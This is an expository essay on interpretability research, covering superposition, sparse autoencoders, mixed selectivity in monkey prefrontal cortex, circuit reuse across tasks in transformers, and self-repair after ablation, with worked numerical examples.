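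Christian Szegedy and colleagues had also found, in 2014, that the pictures that most strongly activated a random combination of units in an image network were as coherent as those for a single unit. However, David Bau and colleagues found in 2017 that replacing an image network's units with rotated mixtures of them sharply reduced the number that matched recognisable concepts. Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the coordinates of BERT's final output. There is much less reason to expect features to line up with those than with the neurons of an MLP layer, each of which applies its own non-linear function.

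### Two features, two neurons and a turn of 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, whether a text is in French and whether it mentions a dog. In the simplest arrangement, neuron 1 has activation 1 for French and neuron 2 has activation 1 for a dog. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, 0.71) for French and (−0.71, 0.71) for a dog. Both neurons now respond to both features, so both are polysemantic.

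But the layer has lost no information, and the two patterns still don't overlap, since they are at right angles (−0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0). A later layer can recover French as 0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2, and dogs as −0.71 × neuron 1 + 0.71 × neuron 2. For a French text about a dog, the activations are (0, 1.41), and each formula gives 1. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation like this to show that polysemantic responses depend on the coordinate system. They therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap, rather than by how neurons respond.

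The example depends on negative activations. Many networks, including InceptionV1, use neurons whose activation can't fall below zero. Two patterns are at right angles if the products of their activations, taken neuron by neuron, add up to zero. When neither pattern contains a negative number, this requires that no neuron be active in both. A neuron that fires for both cats and cars therefore shows that the two patterns overlap in that layer. It doesn't show why, which could be lack of room or an accident of training. In the residual stream, activations can be negative, so two patterns can share a polysemantic coordinate and still be at right angles.

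### Looking for features instead of neurons

If the neurons are the wrong axes, we can try to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small model trained to rewrite a network's activations as sparse combinations of learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give a typical design. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature i is present, then rebuilds x from the features' directions dᵢ:

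fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either absent or present to some degree. Training adjusts the weights eᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance between them.

The two-neuron layer shows why this penalty can find the right directions. The table gives the second term, leaving out λ, for three sets of directions of length 1. Each set can reconstruct all the inputs exactly. (The first needs two directions for neuron 1, one for each sign.)

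| Text | Activations | Neuron axes | French and dog | French, dog and "French with dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, not French | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |

The French and dog directions have a lower sparsity penalty than the neuron axes as long as fewer than about 41% of these texts contain both features. The method therefore finds the features without labels for them, because features are usually absent. But the last column has an even lower penalty, so an autoencoder with a third direction available will use it for the combination, even though the layer was built from only two features. In this case, the number of features found depends on the size of the autoencoder.

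Bricken and colleagues applied the method to their one-layer transformer in 2023 and extracted over 4,000 features from 512 neurons, but it was unclear whether it would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, sarcasm and errors in code. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on activations from text. Altering a feature could change the model's behaviour to match the feature's description.

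Most of these features do not closely match any single neuron. In a sample from the smallest autoencoder, 82% of features had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers.

Still, the recovered features are incomplete, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features never fired across 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. Templeton and colleagues also said they had no rigorous way to test whether the features captured the model's own computation, and their four detailed examples were deliberately simple.

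### Would another run find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so one way to check its features is to retrain it with a different random seed. In an early test, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two seeds across several layers and reported that training was robust.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, got a much less reassuring result with larger autoencoders. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if both the weights that detect it and the direction that writes it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) with those of its partner. Only 42% of the features were shared for the small model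 Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

One of these unshared features fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders trained with the older penalty described above than between those using TopK, a newer design that keeps a fixed number of features active. Agreement also fell as the number of features grew. Both patterns help explain the earlier optimism, since the earlier studies used the older penalty and smaller autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the features are a useful way of dividing up activations, but not a definitive list of what the model uses.

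In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated, for each of 16,384 features, how often a similar one turned up in other runs. The average was about 75%, but many features appeared in almost every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the two can't be compared directly, because the models and sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions that write the features.

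Gerasimov and colleagues deleted randomly chosen features from the reconstruction, four unstable ones for every stable one because the unstable ones fire less. Deleting the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

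The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in each run. To see how this can happen, suppose one run finds three features at right angles to each other, and a second run finds three other directions, also at right angles, which in terms of the original features are (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). None has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any original direction, so by the 0.7 rule none of the original features has reappeared. Yet the two sets span the same three-dimensional space, so either can describe any activation that the other can. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the disagreement between runs is of this kind.

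Stability doesn't prove that a network uses a feature. In the French and dog example, training would favor "French with dog" in every run with a third direction, because it lowers the penalty. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that features change with the size of the autoencoder, and argued that they are not canonical units. Plausible descriptions don't prove that the network uses a feature either. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Thomas Heap and colleagues obtained plausible automatic descriptions from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Random directions raised the same problem for interpreting BERT's neurons.

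### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have found hard-to-label neurons in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed 237 cells recorded while monkeys did a memory task. On each trial, the monkey saw two different pictures in sequence, from a set of four. After a delay, it had to either recognise the sequence or recall it by reproducing it with eye movements. The 12 possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions. Many cells showed mixed selectivity, meaning they responded to combinations of the task variables. For example, a cell might respond to a particular picture only when it came first in the sequence and a recall test would follow.

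Rigotti and colleagues found that they could decode each variable from the whole population even after they had removed every individual cell's selectivity for it. They also argued that the mixing is useful. In a simplified example, cell T is active (1) before a recall test, and cell C is active when the first picture was a cat. A downstream neuron that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't use T and C alone to respond when exactly one of them is active. The totals for T alone and C alone add up to the same amount as the totals for both and neither, so the first two can't both be above the threshold while the last two are both below it.

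Adding a cell M that responds only when both T and C are true solves the problem, because T + C − 2M equals 1 when exactly one is true and 0 otherwise. A linear mixture such as 0.5T + 0.5C would not help, since the downstream neuron could already calculate it from T and C. So the benefit comes from nonlinear mixed selectivity, where the response to a combination differs from the sum of the responses to its parts.

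In the 2013 study's terms, M adds a dimension. The study had 24 conditions, and cells that responded to the test type and the two pictures separately, or to linear mixtures of them, could produce at most 8 dimensions of activity (1 for the test, 3 for each picture, and 1 for the overall level). Rigotti and colleagues estimated that the recorded population came close to the maximum of 24, at which a downstream neuron can learn any yes-or-no classification of the conditions. The dimensionality collapsed on trials where the monkeys made errors, even though the pictures could still be decoded. This links the mixing to behaviour but doesn't show that the collapse caused the errors.

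Mixing can also make individual objects harder to recover. In *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli* (2015), Emin Orhan and Wei Ji Ma calculated how well a decoder can recover individual objects from neurons that respond to several at once. They found that some common forms of mixing reduce accuracy more than a large increase in neural noise would. For example, suppose one neuron's response is a + 0.8b and another's is 0.8a + b, where a and b are the strengths of two objects and each neuron has independent noise with a variance of 1. The best way to recover a is to subtract 0.8 times the second response from the first and divide by 0.36, which raises the noise variance to about 12.7, compared with 1 for unmixed neurons. The 45-degree rotation doesn't increase the noise, because its two patterns are at right angles. Orhan and Ma found that variety in how neurons mix objects partly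 reduces the loss of accuracy, and Rigotti and colleagues did find highly varied mixtures.

Johnston (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, found that neurons that respond to conjunctions can make a code more reliable. Suppose two variables have two values each. A pure code uses four neurons, one per value, and each stimulus makes two of them fire one spike each. If only one variable changes, the distance between the two patterns is 1.41. A mixed code also uses four neurons, one per combination of values, and each stimulus can make one of them fire two spikes. The distance between any two patterns is then 2.83, so the same noise is less likely to turn one pattern into another. However, the number of combinations multiplies as variables are added. Three variables with ten values each would need 30 pure neurons, or 1,000 neurons for the full set of combinations.

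Which signals a neuron should mix depends on the information later neurons use. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* simulated populations of equal size and found that the population of mixed selectivity neurons was better at encoding whether exactly one of two conditions held, but worse at encoding either cue separately.

### How close the two phenomena are

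It is unclear how much of the prefrontal cortex works as Rigotti and colleagues describe. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports some cells that respond only to a number or only to a decision, and others that respond to several of these variables. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* compared the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with the posterior parietal cortex and found only limited nonlinear selectivity in both, though more in the prefrontal area. A review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, reports nearly the opposite, that linear mixing is the marginal kind.

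Finding mixed selectivity doesn't show that a brain developed it for its benefits. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in a simulated "reservoir" had it, even though the network's recurrent connections were random and training left them unchanged. Studies also don't always define mixed selectivity the same way, so their percentages may not be comparable. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* counts a unit in a trained network as mixed if it responds to both red and green, which most people would call responding to colour.

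Mixed selectivity is the closest thing in the brain to polysemanticity. Both are properties of single cells or units, and in both cases a weighted sum over many of them can recover information that no single one represents cleanly. Most evidence for neural reuse, by contrast, concerns whole brain regions.

Polysemantic neurons are less like nonlinear mixed cells in what they combine. The neuron that fires for Korean text and for academic citations will fire for either one alone, and nobody has suggested that the network needs to detect the two together. A nonlinear mixed cell is useful because its response to a combination isn't predicted by its responses to the separate parts. Superposition also puts features into fewer dimensions than there are features, whereas in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex three task variables occupied close to 24 dimensions.

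The two fields also test neurons differently. The monkeys saw four pictures, chosen in advance, and all the variables belonged to one task, so the experiment could not have revealed a cell that also responded to something unrelated. Researchers can run a network on millions of texts and find unexpected inputs that activate a neuron, without having to guess them beforehand. The apparent difference between mixed and polysemantic neurons could therefore shrink if someone recorded the same prefrontal cells while a monkey did many unrelated tasks.

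## Do transformers use the same components for different tasks?

Early circuit studies of language models each examined one task, so they couldn't show whether the components they identified also worked on other tasks. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. The model is tiny by current standards, and the study now matters mostly as the starting point for work on larger models.

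In the first task, indirect object identification, the network has to complete a sentence such as "Ana and Omar went home, and Omar gave the lamp to" with "Ana". Kevin Wang and colleagues had found a circuit for this in a smaller network in 2022. In the second task, Colored Objects, the prompt gives one worked example, then lists three things (such as a red cup, a green pen and a blue bowl) and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the other one in the first task. In the second, it always named one of the three colours, but the colour was right only 49.6% of the time.

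### Two circuits in GPT-2 Medium

Merullo and colleagues found the circuits by path patching. Ordinary activation patching changes one head's output and lets the change spread through everything downstream, so it doesn't show whether the head affects the answer directly or through other heads. Path patching freezes the other attention heads and lets the change reach only a chosen target. The researchers first looked for heads that directly affect the final scores, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on, keeping the top 2% at each stage.

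In the name task, early heads detect that "Omar" occurs twice. Inhibition heads then write a signal into the residual stream that keeps later heads from attending to "Omar". Mover heads, which raise the score of whatever word they attend to, attend to the remaining name. A "negative mover" head also attends to "Omar" and lowers its score.

The colour task starts the same way, with heads that detect the repetition of "pen". Content gatherer heads then bring information about the question to the end of the prompt, and mover heads attend to a colour and raise its score. When the researchers blocked the content gatherers' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the same as guessing among three colours.

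Together, the two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 (78%) were in both. Only the name circuit used the three inhibition heads and the negative mover, and only the colour circuit used the three content gatherers.

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because its solution looked similar to the name task's, so the 78% overlap isn't an estimate for a typical pair of tasks. In the same network, the circuit for giving a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732 had 18 components, four of which were also in the colour circuit and three in the name circuit. The circuit for naming a country's capital shared four of its 16 components with both.

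### Forcing the inhibition heads to work

The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and the answer to the worked example, so they don't help. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the network made no new mistakes. Accuracy rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and to 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover.

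These accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the experimenters had to know which colours were wrong. If a head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, making it attend to the wrong answers would help with almost any multiple-choice question. The change in the mover heads is better evidence, because the experimenters didn't alter those heads directly. After the experimenters changed the inhibition heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. The circuit for the name task predicts this effect.

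The mover heads also do fairly well on the criterion for reuse proposed earlier, that one description written in advance should predict what a component does in a new task. The description "raises the score of the word it attends to" came from the task with names and also held for colours. It fits the task with capitals less well, because some of the same heads attend to "France" and raise the score of "Paris". Early MLP layers seem to have already added information about the capital to the residual stream at that position, so we could broaden the description to say that a mover head moves whatever information it finds there, but this predicts less. One mover head also had an odd bias toward "brown", raising its score even when the word appeared only in the worked example.

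### How much overlap chance would give

Two random sets of *a* and *b* components from a network with *N* components will share *ab*/*N* components on average. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads, of which the name circuit had 29 and the colour circuit had 28. By chance, the two circuits would share about 2 heads (29 × 28 / 384), but they shared 25.

In two larger versions of GPT-2, Merullo and colleagues compared only the ten heads with the strongest direct effect on each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and none in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200. In GPT-2 XL, two random sets of ten heads would share none about 92% of the time, so the overlap is no better than chance. Yet five of the ten heads from the name task in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of job in the colour task, four as movers and one as a negative mover. Hu and colleagues cite such results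 as evidence that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that implement it change. *ab*/*N* only counts identical heads, so it can't detect this kind of similarity.

A similar pattern appears in contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that searches using different relations between words found different sets of heads, but that these sets repeatedly shared a subset whose effect transferred to other relations.

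Circuit size also affects the result. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) found circuits for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They built each circuit by adding connections between components until it recovered 85% of the model's performance, so some circuits were much larger than others. The circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of the connections on average, and the one for Colored Objects contained 3.00%.

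The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union, is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of the circuits. If a circuit of 71 connections lies entirely inside one of 300, this measure gives 71/300, or 0.24. Recall, the share of one circuit that the other contains, is 1 for the smaller circuit. But recall favours large circuits, since a circuit that contained the whole network would score 1 against every other circuit. The median intersection over union between tasks was 0.11.

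Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, instead fixed the number of components selected per prompt. For six tasks in five models, they took the top 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks on each of 1,000 prompts, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the prompts. The table compares the overlaps from these studies with those of random sets of the same sizes, all measured as intersection over union.

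| Study | Size of the circuits | Measured overlap | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues, GPT-2 Medium | 29 and 28 of 384 heads | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Merullo and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | 10 and 10 of 720 heads | 0.33 | 0.007 |
| Merullo and colleagues, GPT-2 XL | 10 and 10 of 1,200 heads | 0 | 0.004 |
| Hanna and colleagues | For example, 0.71% and 3.00% of connections | 0.11 (median) | 0.006 |
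| Li and Subramani | About 10% of heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.05 |

Raising the threshold also raises the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets that each contain 1% of a network's components have an expected overlap of about 0.005, compared with 0.05 for sets of 10% and 0.18 for sets of 30%.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on how we draw the random sets. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models Li and Subramani studied, has 672 attention heads and 28 MLP blocks. If two circuits each contain 40 heads and 20 blocks, two random sets of 60 components would share about 5. But if every task needs most of the blocks, it is fairer to draw the heads and the blocks separately, which gives 40 × 40 / 672 + 20 × 20 / 28, or about 17 shared components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) makes a similar correction for layers when comparing the heads involved in lying and in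 sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). It also selects the top √*N* of *N* heads for each task, so chance gives about one shared head in a network of any size. Even then, the ratio of actual overlap to chance is misleading because it depends on the size of the network. If half the selected heads are shared, the overlap is 6 times chance in a network with 144 heads and 16 times chance in one with 1,024.

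### Shared parts that every task needs

High overlap may only mean that some components are useful for every task. Li and Subramani tested this by removing circuits, since removing a circuit that is specific to its task should harm that task more than removing another task's circuit does. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 points with a second. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start-of-text marker.

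The two methods also found different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of only 0.23. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

When Li and Subramani looked for circuits of single MLP neurons instead, most of the sharing disappeared. Removing a task's own neurons harmed it 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's neurons, and the circuits of different tasks barely overlapped, except for two sets of questions from the same science benchmark. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two tasks can use the same block without using the same neurons. Anderson's count of active domains per brain region also fell when he used smaller regions. However, the neuron circuits describe only a small part of what happens on any one prompt. The neurons that recurred across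 a task's prompts made up a median of only about 4% of the circuit for a single prompt, compared with 89% for heads and blocks under the first method.

### One operation or several

To call a shared head reused, we need to know what operation it performs as well as what it is used for. Induction heads are a clear example. When a word occurs for the second time, an induction head attends to the word that followed it the first time and raises that word's score as the next word. In a text that contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", it raises the score of "Lovelace". Merullo and colleagues checked the early heads in both of their circuits by running them on repeated sequences of random, meaningless tokens, which tests the operation separately from any particular use.

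Callum McDougall and colleagues studied another example in 2023, a head in GPT-2 Small that performs copy suppression. If earlier layers favour a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the word and lowers its score. Wang and colleagues had described the same head as a negative mover of names in the circuit for the name task. McDougall and colleagues attributed 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text to copy suppression, so the name task was only one use of a more general operation.

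Successor heads, which Rhys Gould and colleagues described in 2023, are a less clear-cut case. They raise the score of the next item in a series, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday", much like the counting head in the toy system. But on ordinary text, one such head in a Pythia model also completed acronyms, copied words and favoured larger numbers. Favouring larger numbers is arguably related to counting, but knowing how the head handles days of the week would not have been enough to predict that it completes acronyms.

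Most attention heads may do several things. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head in GPT-2 Small. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads were polysemantic. The true share could be higher, because a head whose top ten features all fit one role may have other roles outside those ten. But the estimate also depends on how people describe the features. An induction head completes names, dates and computer code, so someone who sorted its features by topic would call it polysemantic even if it does the same thing in each case.

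Shared heads can also have different effects in different tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) studies heads whose outputs reflect which task the model is doing. On average, two ways of prompting for the same task shared 73% of these heads, and the shared heads produced the same output in both. Heads shared by different tasks often produced a different output in each.

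In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) held the facts in the prompt fixed and changed only the instruction. Each prompt lists which arrows exist between three points, A, B and C. In one task, the model has to say whether there is a path from A through B to C, and in the other, whether an arrow goes straight from A to C. In five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers slightly changed one attention head's output and measured the effect on later heads. In the smallest model, changing the task more than doubled one head's effect on a later head, from 0.0107 to 0.0238, and nearly eliminated its effect on another, from -0.0145 to 0.001.

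They also report that these patterns of influence changed more between tasks than the components' importance did. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because one late point in the residual stream accounts for at least 97.8% of the importance profile (measured by squared length), which leaves the profile little room to change.

They then switched the task in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B by changing the models' activations. They kept the written instruction to read the first fact, but added to the early activations the average difference in activations between prompts that ask for the second fact and prompts that ask for the first. The models then read the second fact, and the same later heads responded to different facts than before.

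A head that reads whichever fact the task calls for would behave this way, so the result is compatible with the head having a single working. The toy's copying head also output "Ana" in one task and "Oslo" in another. The changes in influence fit Anderson's account, in which a brain region keeps its working but changes its partners. How much the partners matter seems to vary between models, though. When Mohapatra and Bassett predicted a later head's response, using measurements from the current task instead of averaging over both tasks reduced the error by 53.6% in Gemma but only 5.0% in Qwen.

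### A language network in a language model

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied a method from brain imaging to language models. They compared the models' responses to sentences and to made-up words, as Fedorenko and colleagues had done for Broca's area, and selected the units whose responses differed most. Removing these units harmed language performance more than removing the same number of other units did.

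Hanna and colleagues object that a few outlier neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in their layer. A contrast based on differences in activation will tend to select these neurons, and setting them to zero can severely impair the model even if they have nothing to do with language. They instead looked for a language network among their circuits, five for "formal" tasks such as grammar and word meaning and five for "functional" tasks such as recalling facts or tracking objects. The median overlap was 0.15 between formal circuits and 0.11 between formal and functional ones, a small difference.

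Running each circuit on the other tasks, with the rest of the model fed activations from a misleading input, did reveal a separation between formal and functional circuits. Both kinds did better on other tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type. So circuits that share few connections can still partly perform each other's tasks.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, applied a localizer to 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose responses differed most between grammatical sentences and ungrammatical versions of them. Units for different kinds of agreement (such as between subject and verb, or between a pronoun and the noun it refers to) overlapped by 15% to 23%, while units for agreement and units for other kinds of grammar overlapped by 6% to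 8%.

Chance would give a 1% overlap, but a change in meaning provides a more useful baseline. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues changed a noun or verb in a way that affected only the meaning, the units for this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is close to the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, so some of the sharing may reflect a general response to odd sentences. The percentages also look larger than Hanna and colleagues' figures because they are shares of one set instead of the union of both. For two sets of equal size, a 20% overlap is an intersection over union of 0.11.

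The overlap fell to about 1% when the researchers randomly relabelled grammatical sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, so outlier neurons don't explain the selected units. Removing the units selected for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units, but the effect ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another. These tests show that the units matter for their own phenomenon, but not that the shared units do the same thing for each kind of agreement.

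### Shared and separate languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that, across 57 languages, the units for subject-verb agreement overlapped more when the languages had more similar grammar. The overlap for Serbo-Croatian and Czech was 72%. In one multilingual model, the agreement units for English overlapped by 10% with those for Russian, but by only 2% with those for Chinese.

Templeton and colleagues found features that respond to one concept in several languages, which is another sign of sharing, but models also have features for particular languages. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that removing two such features harmed predictions in their own language much more than in others. Removing several French features together harmed French predictions more than their separate effects would suggest, but other languages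 showed no such extra effect.

*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) set 1% of the parameters in a shared core to zero, which made next-word prediction worse by several orders of magnitude. Lesions to language-specific parameters had more selective effects. A model that had stopped working altogether would also predict badly, so the first result doesn't show that the core is specialised for language.

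A full double dissociation between languages is harder to find. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models by removing neurons selective for Chinese or English. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the English neurons reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five. The results also changed with the method for identifying important neurons.

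### An atlas of features

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a method modelled on atlases that divide the brain into parcels. It groups sparse autoencoder features by how strongly they respond to a large collection of tasks, then describes each group and links it to broader capabilities. A combined score for the quality of the grouping and the descriptions was highest at 270 parcels. The search stopped at 300, close to that peak, so the result is weak evidence that the features naturally divide into 270 parts.

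The parcels have some coherence. Texts that strongly activated the same parcel were more alike than texts that activated different ones (0.638 against 0.433 on a similarity scale), and suppressing the parcels linked to a capability lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. But the method groups features by the tasks that activate them, so features in the same parcel have similar uses and could still work quite differently. The map is also designed to let one parcel contribute to several capabilities, so finding such parcels isn't evidence of reuse. One way to test for reuse would be to paste a parcel's activity from one task into another and check whether the parcel's description predicts the result.

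## Do transformers have several ways to do the same thing?

The name circuit that shared so many heads with the colour task is also the best-known case of the opposite pattern, in which several components can do one job. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small picks the right one of two names to finish a sentence. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 points above the wrong one, and three name mover heads contributed most directly to this gap. To check for other heads that did the same job, the researchers replaced the outputs of all three at once with each head's average over similar sentences with unrelated names. The gap shrank by only 5%.

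Other heads had started to favour the right name. Wang and colleagues examined how the eight with the strongest direct influence, which they called backup name movers, behaved in the intact network. Four behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that one backup head attended to the right name even before the removal, and that its direct contribution to the gap rose from 0.07 to 0.21 afterwards. That increase is small next to a gap of 3.56, so a single backup can't explain the recovery.

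### What a single ablation measures

A component's direct effect is what the component itself adds to the answer's score, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter removes the component and lets all later components respond. An invented network shows how the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a component should also disturb the components that depend on it.

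| Contribution to the right answer's score | Intact | A removed | D removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head B, a backup for A | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Head C, which opposes A's output | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Head D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The network loses 0.4 points without A and 0.8 without D, so single ablations make D look twice as important as A, although A contributes two and a half times as much as D. Of the 1.6 points that the network recovers after losing A, 1.1 come from B and 0.5 from C. The network would lose only 0.1 points without B, so the separate losses from A and B add up to 0.5, but it loses 1.6 when both are removed. A and B contribute 2.1 points together, but the loss is smaller because C still relaxes, which recovers 0.5 points.

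McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model from Google DeepMind. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In most layers, the total effect on the answer's score was smaller than the direct effect. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which tended to lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

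Wang and colleagues guessed that GPT-2 learned its backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. But Chinchilla also shows self-repair, and DeepMind trained it without dropout, so self-repair can arise without it. Dropout might still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues also describe two simple systems that can't be distinguished by a single ablation. In one, a component adds 2 points and a later one takes them away, so the pair contributes nothing. In the other, a component adds 2 points and a later one supplies them only if the first is missing. Removing the first component leaves the score unchanged in both, but only the second system has a backup.

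### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one attention head at a time in models of up to 7 billion parameters, using general text instead of a single task. They defined

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 points and removing it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

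Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average, but the recovery was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens almost none of the lost score was recovered, and on others the score ended up higher than before the removal. For many heads, how much the head contributed was not clearly related to how much the score fell when it was removed. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

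Some of the repair involved no other head or neuron. Before a transformer turns its residual stream into scores, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor *S* that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor *S′* and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it except normalisation,

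change in score = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original score + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The score falls by 1.02 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed. When the researchers replaced the output of one head in a small Pythia model with its output from other text, *S′* was smaller than *S* on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. When they replaced it with zeros, *S′* was smaller on all of those tokens.

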